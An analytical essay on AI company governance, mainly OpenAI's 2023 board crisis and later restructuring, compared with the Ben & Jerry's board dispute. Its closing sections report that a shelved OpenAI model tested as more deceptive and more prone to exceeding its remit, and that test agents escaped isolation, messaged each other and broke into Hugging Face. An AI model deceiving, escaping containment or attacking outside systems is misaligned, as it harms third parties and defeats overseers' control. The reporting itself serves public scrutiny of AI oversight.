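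Meetings would not have made the directors as popular as Altman, and managers might see regular contact with staff as interference. Taylor has described his own job as chair as governance rather than "day-to-day operations", which is the normal view of the role. But a director can stay out of daily operations and still be well known to the people who may one day have to choose between the board and the chief executive. Of the four remedies, regular contact with staff seems the most useful for the least money, though it takes years of preparation, while the others mostly require legal work.

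### Can staff use the same power for safety?

Employees who can leave can also restrain a chief executive. In May 2024, after current and former staff objected to OpenAI's exit agreements, the company released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff report dangers to directors, regulators and independent experts without retaliation.

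In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The same month, AI researchers and legal experts made a similar argument to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*. The nonprofit kept control in the restructuring that followed. It is hard to tell how much the former employees' arguments contributed, because the attorneys general had legal powers that the employees lacked.

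Resignations over safety have achieved less. When OpenAI dissolved the AGI readiness team in 2024, it told members they could look for other jobs at the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. Her departure did not lead OpenAI to restore the team.

Safety researchers probably couldn't stop a dangerous release by threatening to resign on their own. If a dozen of them leave a company of several hundred, the remaining employees' shares lose little value, so those employees have little reason to follow quickly. The managers also have fewer critics afterwards. The researchers would need the engineers who train and run the models to join them, and those engineers would need to believe that enough of their colleagues would do the same.

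## What legal backing do mission-protecting directors need?

OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had no legal power to overrule the directors but defeated them anyway, so there is reason to doubt that better legal drafting would have made the dismissal last. Legal scholars disagree even about whether directors who guard a mission need more protection from investors or less.

### Too little or too much?

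The more common view is that such directors will do too little because financial pressure will prevail. Roberto Tallarita wrote in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Harvard Business Review, 2023) that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", since companies like OpenAI need so much cash from investors. In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that directors appointed for the public interest usually have neither shareholders nor money behind them, and call their influence "largely symbolic". Fried and Reiter, who quote both works, also attribute this view to Weiss and to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

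Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that mission guardians may also do too much. A company can reward a manager for raising profits by paying them in shares, but nobody can design a similar bonus for benefiting humanity, because that goal is too open-ended to measure. Investors also cannot replace the guardians, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals". If guardians misjudge a situation, or care more about taking a stand than about achieving anything, nobody can stop them. They may then harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They call the danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the company where they think it first came true.

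Fried and Reiter favour an emergency exit for investors, such as the one at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can end the arrangement. They admit that such an exit makes it more likely that the mission's guardians will do too little. People who worry about directors doing too little will instead want to make them harder to remove and give them more vetoes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will endanger investors soon, and think those directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first. Fried and Reiter worry about later directors, whom nobody can predict. Fried told Fortune that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

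### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the ice-cream company to campaign for social causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 for $43.60 a share. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that a group including Cohen had offered $38. The company's board insisted that any buyer accept an independent board to protect the social mission, and Unilever agreed.

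The merger agreement gave Unilever control of finance and operations, and the power to choose the chief executive after consulting the board. It gave the independent board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if the directors reasonably thought the step would damage the brand's integrity.

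Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board was there for good: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors and the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, quote this remark in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

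For about twenty years, Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would betray the social mission, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan. The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and kept genetically modified ones out of the products. They considered more than once whether to sue Unilever, but did not do so until 2022.

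### From the Israel decision to an empty board

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan how to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

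The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". He did this against the wishes of the directors, who publicly disowned the promise. Fried and Reiter argue that it could not have worked, because Israeli law forbids companies that sell in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements.

At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and both Zinger and a group of investors sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently handing over the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that the Ben & Jerry's directors voted 5–2 to take Unilever to court, with Unilever's two appointees against. The board and Unilever settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the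 board's authority, give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, and support Palestinian almond farmers.

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking further donations and statements about Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of President Trump, and also said it had forced out Ben & Jerry's chief executive for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

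In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the foundation's trustees had resisted "basic oversight". In *BJF Announces Suspension of Operations* (2026), the foundation called the review behind the decision "pretextual".

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years on the board, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct and left. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

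A Magnum spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "nonsensical" to say Magnum had dismantled the board, because three directors had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign. This explanation does not cover the other three, who lost their seats under a rule Magnum had just written. The directors argue that Unilever had promised not to remove them unless their colleagues requested it, and that the new rules were a way to remove them anyway.

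Ben & Jerry's independent directors have mostly lost in court so far. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel in New York dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. But they could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments they said Unilever had missed. The ruling was mainly about who could sue, so it did not settle whether Magnum was entitled to remove them.

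Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026). Neither side has proved its accusations.

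### Did the directors do too much?

Fried and Reiter make a good case that the decision on Israel backfired. The directors wanted to end sales in the settlements. Zinger's licence was due to run out in 2022, but Zinger now owns the local rights and can sell there for as long as the business lasts. The directors also lost their seats, although later disputes with Unilever and Magnum contributed.

The decision's cost to Unilever's investors is much harder to estimate. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's market value very quickly fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same days, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, long enough for many other things to affect the share price. The pension funds sold nearly $1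 billion of holdings, less than 1% of the company's value. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also faced investors' complaints about the company's performance and a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors went beyond their mandate. The merger agreement allowed the social mission to evolve only in ways consistent with its history, which they say was about the environment, charity and food ingredients. They add that the company's articles describe the mission as "nonpartisan". Their reading seems too narrow. The mission statement that van den Hoek quotes from the merger documents also refers to injustice in "international communities" and to "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". The directors say the company had spoken out on the Gulf War and Cold War military spending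 before Unilever bought it. Unilever at first said it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. The directors' decision may have been unwise, but it is not clear that they lacked the right to make it.

This case could also support the view that guardians do too little. The directors had a written power over the trademark, but when they used it in a way that seriously harmed Unilever, the company bypassed them. The next owner then replaced them. On this reading, the directors failed because their legal protection was too weak, which would be a reason to strengthen it.

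Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the paper's disputes, but doesn't say which dispute or which side. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers should know it, especially since the paper takes much of its account of 2021 and 2022 from a Unilever subsidiary's court filings. The directors' brief is just as partisan in the other direction.

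### Does the argument carry over to OpenAI?

Fried and Reiter's warning is based on two of the three companies that have had such guardians. They acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely. With so few cases, a different chair at Ben & Jerry's or a single different vote at OpenAI could have changed the pattern. The two companies also differ in an important way, because OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business, while those at Ben & Jerry's shared power with an owner that ran its finances and chose its chief executive.

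The directors' motives at OpenAI are also disputed. Fried and Reiter themselves cite *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), by the legal scholars Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, for the tensions between Altman and several directors, but reply that the damage was the same whatever the motives were. That may be enough for an investor, who loses the same money either way. But if the directors dismissed Altman because they could not trust him, as most of the sworn evidence suggests, the crisis is weak evidence about the dangers of pursuing a mission. Directors of ordinary companies also dismiss chief executives who mislead them, and sometimes do it badly.

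Investors narrowly avoided harm. The employee share sale went ahead after Altman's return, and the company has since become far more valuable.

The claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe is the most important and the hardest to test. Fried told Gioino that the directors were not "bad people" but that overall safety seems to have been harmed, since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and leading researchers left. The paper says, a little more cautiously, that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. Its main examples are the departures of Sutskever and Murati. But Murati had worked for Altman's return, so it is odd to blame her later departure on the directors' attempt to remove him. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and might have left anyway.

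We can't know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Toner and McCauley might have kept their seats and stopped a dangerous release in 2025, or they might have stayed on a board that heard little from its managers and stopped nothing. The departure of two safety-minded directors and a chief scientist was a real loss, but its size depends on how much they would have achieved by staying, and McCauley at least already doubted that the nonprofit was overseeing the business.

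The "too little" and "too much" accounts can both be true of the same board. OpenAI's directors put up for years with behaviour they disliked, then used their strongest power almost overnight. Ben & Jerry's directors kept their quarrels private for two decades before a public break. In both companies, the directors might have done better with smaller powers used more often, so that managers and investors got used to being overruled occasionally.

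### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are weak comparisons

Investors have long put money into companies that a charity or foundation controls, such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue convincingly that these two large, successful companies offer little reassurance about OpenAI's similar structure.

A trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey. Its trustees choose their own successors and Hershey's directors, much as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do at OpenAI. But the trustees' duty is to keep the school funded, and both the school and the other shareholders benefit if Hershey sells more chocolate. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors must put stockholders first.

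The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The company's dividends pay for most of this, so the foundation also has a financial interest in the company doing well.

OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, which may require giving up a profitable product. The trust that controls Hershey would face a similar conflict only if its purpose were to reduce how much sugar people eat. Foundations or trusts also control the engineering group Bosch, the clothing company Patagonia and the browser maker Mozilla, but these companies avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors to disappoint.

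OpenAI does resemble Hershey in one way, because its nonprofit owned 26% of the business after the 2025 restructuring and can spend its share of the gains on charitable work. Fried and Reiter note that the nonprofit's directors therefore have some reason to want profits. This makes a clash with investors less likely, but it gives the directors a respectable reason to approve a risky product, because the money will go to good causes.

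### Which legal powers did the 2023 board have?

Lawyers can protect a mission in several ways, and OpenAI's directors already had most of them in November 2023.

| Legal protection | What it secures | Did OpenAI's board have it in 2023? | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to appoint directors | Control over who makes future decisions | Yes, the directors chose their successors | Fill seats while the board was split three to three |
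| Protection from removal | Freedom to defy investors | Yes, only fellow directors could remove a director | Stop people from pressing directors to resign |
| Veto over particular decisions | Power to stop a release or a sale | In effect, because the board controlled the business | Help directors who did not hear of a decision in time |
| Duty to put the mission or safety first | A defence against claims that directors wronged investors | Yes for the mission, with no separate rule for safety | Persuade employees that the directors were right |
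| Contracts with investors | Promises that investors must keep | Partly, since investors accepted that the mission came first | Stop Microsoft from hiring the staff |
| Enforcement by a court or attorney general | Outside help if somebody breaks the rules | Partly, since state attorneys general supervise charities | Make engineers stay |

Appointment rights and protection from removal matter most when an owner wants the directors gone. In the spring of 2025 van den Hoek compared the protections at Ben & Jerry's and concluded that control over board seats had proved "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than contractual promises. Within a year Magnum had emptied the board by changing who was eligible to serve. The directors say the merger agreement ruled this out, but it did not do so clearly enough to keep them in their seats during the dispute. A lawyer drafting such a clause today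 would also want to stop the owner from using term limits, codes of conduct, board size or directors' pay to force directors out. Van den Hoek also notes that the agreement had no procedure for revising the structure if circumstances changed.

OpenAI's directors had no owner who could rewrite their bylaws. They gave up their seats because they thought the company would lose its employees if they stayed, and no clause about removal could have prevented that.

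A veto over a specific decision is narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, and easier to use. If directors delay a model by two months, the staff keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive. Microsoft would have had much more trouble recruiting 700 people over a postponed release. The directors also need to prove less, because they can ask for more tests without accusing anybody of lying. However, a veto would not have solved the OpenAI board's problem with Altman, because directors who cannot believe what a chief executive tells them about safety cannot know when to use it.

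People can also get around a veto. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that harmed the brand, so Unilever transferred the Israeli rights itself. A useful veto has to cover every deal with the same practical effect as the one it is meant to block. For an AI company, that would include deals that let a partner release the model, as Microsoft did in India, or that license the technology to somebody else.

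The directors' legal duties probably already supported them, a view for which Fried and Reiter cite Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen's article *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). But when Kwon accused them of breaching those duties, they had to respond under pressure, without anything as clear as a sentence in the company's charter saying that directors cannot be liable for putting safety first. OpenAI adopted such a sentence in 2025.

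OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations. Delaware law protects a decision by such a company's directors about how to balance profit against other interests if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that the courts had given no guidance on how directors should balance these interests.

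A Delaware court has since considered part of this question in a case described by Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was running out of time to meet the terms of its debt. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue that raised two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85% and diluted everyone else. Other stockholders sued, saying the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

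In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must generally seek the best price for stockholders, a rule named after the Revlon case. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that this rule does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because its directors have other interests to balance. Cook dismissed the case, partly because the stockholders had shown no good reason to think the committee was uninformed. Cook left open whether courts should look more closely at how directors balance these interests when control of the company changes.

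The law protects almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors choose, so it protects a safety-minded director who turns down a lucrative deal as much as a director who accepts one. But the protection depends on directors informing themselves before they decide. OpenAI's 2023 directors had barely checked their evidence, so a similar rule might not have protected them, even though they had no financial interest in the outcome.

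Contracts can bind people whom the directors do not control. The agreements that put OpenAI's mission first made it hard for investors and employees to win a lawsuit over lost money, but did not oblige them to help the directors. Even after accepting the Charter, investors could press for Altman's return and engineers could move to Microsoft. Of the protections in the table, a contract with Microsoft was the most likely to have changed the outcome, because it could have set terms for recruitment and access to computing power before the dispute.

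### Who can enforce a mission?

Ben & Jerry's directors had broad powers and a signed promise, but they could not enforce most of that promise on the company's behalf. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that Judge Castel acknowledged the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. The agreement contained an exhaustive list of the directors' powers, which did not include a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's.

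The merger agreement allowed Ben & Jerry's to ask a court to stop a breach. But if the independent directors cannot go to court for the company, the owner's appointees decide whether it sues. Unilever, and later Magnum, would have had to let their own subsidiary sue them. The directors argued that this made their rights "illusory", and in practice they were right, whatever the agreement's correct legal meaning. One sentence allowing a majority of the independent directors to sue in the company's name would have avoided the problem.

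They would also have needed money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation describes itself as a $6 million charity opposing a multi-billion-dollar company, and it lost its main source of income during the case. Ben & Jerry's directors complained in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them. Directors who may have to sue the owner should have a legal budget that the owner cannot cut.

The public has even less power to enforce a mission at a public benefit corporation. Its directors owe no legal duty to the people the mission is meant to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 2% was worth $7.6 billion. Stockholders with that much invested are unlikely to sue because the company put profit ahead of its mission.

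The state attorney general is a stronger outside guardian of a nonprofit's mission, and can go to court if the directors neglect it. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In 2002, for example, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale of Hershey, and the trustees dropped the plan. But Tallarita wrote in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) that state attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. They are also politicians, and may hesitate to act against a large local employer. Donors' lawsuits are not a dependable substitute. Musk lost his because he sued too late.

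Courts are also slow. The Ben & Jerry's directors filed their second lawsuit in November 2024, and in August 2026 they were still arguing about which claims could proceed. The OpenAI crisis lasted from Friday to Tuesday. Even a judge who agreed with OpenAI's directors that weekend could not have ordered several hundred engineers to stay at the company.

OpenAI's directors could also have benefited from talking to an attorney general before they dismissed Altman. If they had shown their evidence to the Delaware attorney general's office in October 2023 and it had opened an inquiry, they could have told employees that a public official was examining the matter. That would have made it harder for Altman's supporters to call the dismissal a coup. The office might have declined to get involved, or the news might have leaked. It might also have advised the directors to collect better evidence first,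 which would have helped them more than another clause in the bylaws.

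## What did OpenAI change after the crisis?

The directors who dismissed Altman had wide powers and almost no written procedures for using them. OpenAI has since written many, including some it adopted voluntarily in 2024. The attorneys general of Delaware and California required the strongest provisions in October 2025 as a condition of letting the company restructure.

### A larger board and new rules

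The settlement left OpenAI with three directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, after negotiations in which Nadella had a say. Altman had to give up his board seat and accept an inquiry into his conduct.

In March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished that inquiry, the board reappointed Altman as a director and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann. Microsoft, an investor with no right to appoint directors, had therefore proposed one of the board's seven members, though that does not make her Microsoft's agent.

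Besides the staff hotline and the stricter conflict-of-interest policy, the board announced governance guidelines and more committees the same day, including one for mission and strategy. The announcement did not specify what managers had to report about safety or how directors should investigate a chief executive. Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the conflict policy is. OpenAI had still not disclosed the policy's details in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the April 2025 open letter of that name.

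### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month its Superalignment team broke up. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it, so he was helping to supervise his own safety decisions.

This arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who had joined the board in August, became its chair. A board resolution of 15 September made the committee responsible for overseeing how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns. Two years later the full resolution was still not public.

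### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have made another dismissal like Altman's almost impossible. The business would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would keep a "significant" stake but lose control, and would concentrate on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Fried and Reiter cite a report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

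Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review in October 2024. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. The company refused. TechCentral relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's directors to block hostile buyers. Altman and the board therefore also had a commercial reason to let the nonprofit keep some power. In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

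OpenAI gave up the plan in early May 2025. It told employees that it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because OpenAI needed their approval. But OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

The revised plan kept the nonprofit in control of the PBC. Not For Private Gain objected that the PBC's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the charter. The campaigners got part of what they wanted in October.

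### What the states required in October 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Jennings and Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, subject to conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

**Control of the board.** The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC and remove any of them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The Foundation kept a 26% stake, and the shareholders who own the other 74% cannot elect directors. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with votes when it wrote that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control".

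CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement was full of loopholes. One is that the Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' written notice to California. Bonta's office could go to court in that time, but it has no veto.

Under the company's charter, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. No director can be liable for following this rule. On all other issues, the usual balancing for a public benefit corporation applies.

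How widely the rule applies therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. Suppose managers want to release a model two weeks early to beat a competitor, and the safety team wants those two weeks for more tests. The board must ignore the lost sales if it treats the release date as a safety question, but may consider them if it treats the date as a commercial one. Fried and Reiter expect safety issues to arise in many AI projects, which would make the rule very broad. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the rule's wording.

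The new rule is also narrower, putting the mission first only in matters of safety and security, whereas in 2023 it came first in every decision. Fortune quotes the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who thinks changes to OpenAI's mission statement show that profits now matter more to the company than safety. The older mission was to build AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity", and the main clause no longer includes the word "safe", though this probably matters less than the narrower duty.

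The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures and can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract, also unpublished, is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee's chair, Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings. He must also receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about safety. The outside directors of 2023 would have welcomed these rights. But the rights only guarantee that Kolter knows as much as the company's directors, who may know too little.

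The states also gave OpenAI a year to find a second Foundation director who would stay off the company's board. Christiano joined the Foundation's board seven weeks before the deadline, which satisfies Delaware's condition. But California's condition refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, so on a strict reading that person had to be on the board already in October 2025.

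### Can investors now remove directors?

Investors gained one new right under the company's charter. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to one-third of the board in any twelve months. The company's board had nine members in autumn 2026, so investors could remove three. The Foundation could immediately replace them with anyone it liked, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the right has "little bite".

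At first, investors could not have used the removal power without Microsoft. When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and employees 47%. Excluding the Foundation's shares, Microsoft held 36.5% of the rest. If each share carries one vote, that is enough to block a removal, because the other shareholders together have only 63.5%.

Selling new shares reduces every existing holder's percentage. If Microsoft buys none of them, its portion of the non-Foundation votes falls to one-third when the new shares make up about 6.5% of the enlarged company. (If the new shares are a fraction *x* of the company, Microsoft's portion is 27(1 − *x*) ÷ (100 − 26(1 − *x*)).) In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, they would make up about 14% of the company.

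| | October 2025 | After the 2026 funding round, if Microsoft bought no new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% |
| Other investors and employees | 47% | 54.6% |
| Microsoft's part of non-Foundation votes | 36.5% | 29.8% |
| Can Microsoft block a removal alone? | Yes | No |
| Can the others remove directors without Microsoft? | No | Yes, if nearly all of them agree |

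The ownership figures in the second column are estimates. Microsoft has probably lost its power to block, because it would have had to buy about a fifth of the new shares to keep it. In a repeat of 2023, investors could use the removal right to embarrass the directors but not to overrule the Foundation.

### Could the 2023 dismissal happen again?

The directors could still dismiss Altman, but they would need more votes. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarises an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness, of bylaws that OpenAI adopted during the restructuring. Dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. That means six of the eight must agree, compared with four of six in 2023, and any three can block the dismissal.

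The Foundation could get round this by replacing the reluctant company directors with people willing to vote for the dismissal. If its eleven-member board still decides by simple majority, that would take six votes. Four of the eight would be enough if Kolter and Christiano joined them. This is a good practical reason to keep some Foundation directors off the company's board, although replacing several directors to dismiss a chief executive would look even more like a coup than the events of 2023 did.

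The new legal protection might not cover such a dismissal either. The mission-only rule applies to safety and security, and both Lightcap's memo and the WilmerHale summary denied that the 2023 dismissal was about safety. Directors who dismissed a chief executive only for misleading them might have to defend the decision under the ordinary balancing rule. Their defense would be stronger if they could show that the false statements concerned a safety review.

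The near-complete overlap of the two boards is a more immediate obstacle. All nine company directors also sit on the Foundation's board, and directors who have approved a product launch for the company are unlikely to condemn it when they meet as the Foundation's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This has some merit, because a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on the company for its information, much as Toner and McCauley did. California requires the shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board, which the company's compliance officer helps to provide.

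Not For Private Gain also questions how independent the directors are. Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to appear on its website. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has the power to stop any release.

Fried and Reiter think the legal risk to investors remains, because a PBC's duties hardly restrain the Foundation's directors. But they doubt that the present directors will act as their predecessors did, partly because whoever chose them presumably expected them to behave differently. OpenAI's rivals have also caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would protect the public less, and engineers could take any abandoned project elsewhere.

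The Foundation's financial incentives support the same conclusion. It now has $167 billion to lose, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI says the Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

This prediction seems right for a sudden dismissal. It is less convincing for safety decisions, especially now that Christiano has joined the committee, four months after Fried and Reiter's paper appeared. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and thinks developers should slow down when necessary. He is therefore unlikely to treat the committee's power as a formality, although he has only one vote on the committee.

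None of the new rules stops employees from leaving for a competitor. The possible stock market listing in 2027 would change the pressures again. Employees could sell their shares whenever insider trading rules allowed, so a dismissal would no longer put a single large share sale at risk. But investors' judgment of the directors would show in the share price within minutes. More shareholders could also sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, because Delaware law requires plaintiffs in a listed PBC to hold only 2% of the company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

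### Has the committee used its powers?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. So the committee delayed at least two models without losing the staff, the investors or the chief executive, which makes vetoing a release look much easier than dismissing a chief executive. But Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for these delays. Since nobody resisted, the delays also do not show whether the committee could stop a release that managers badly wanted.

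OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is harder to interpret. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credits the company for it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also presents it as OpenAI's own choice.

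The committee may still have played a part. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on new models. But managers may have withdrawn this model before the committee needed to vote, perhaps because they expected it to refuse. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish that kind of influence from a committee having nothing to do.

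The break-ins of summer 2026 are the most worrying case. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account suggests that OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

- **12 May:** Agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving one another messages.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
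- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server.
- **7 July:** OpenAI had repaired the server and resumed the tests.

About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Kolter had not commented publicly when Сизов's article appeared on 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of the company's approach to safety. The company slowed some of its training in August and promised new safeguards, but it is unclear whether the committee required either step.

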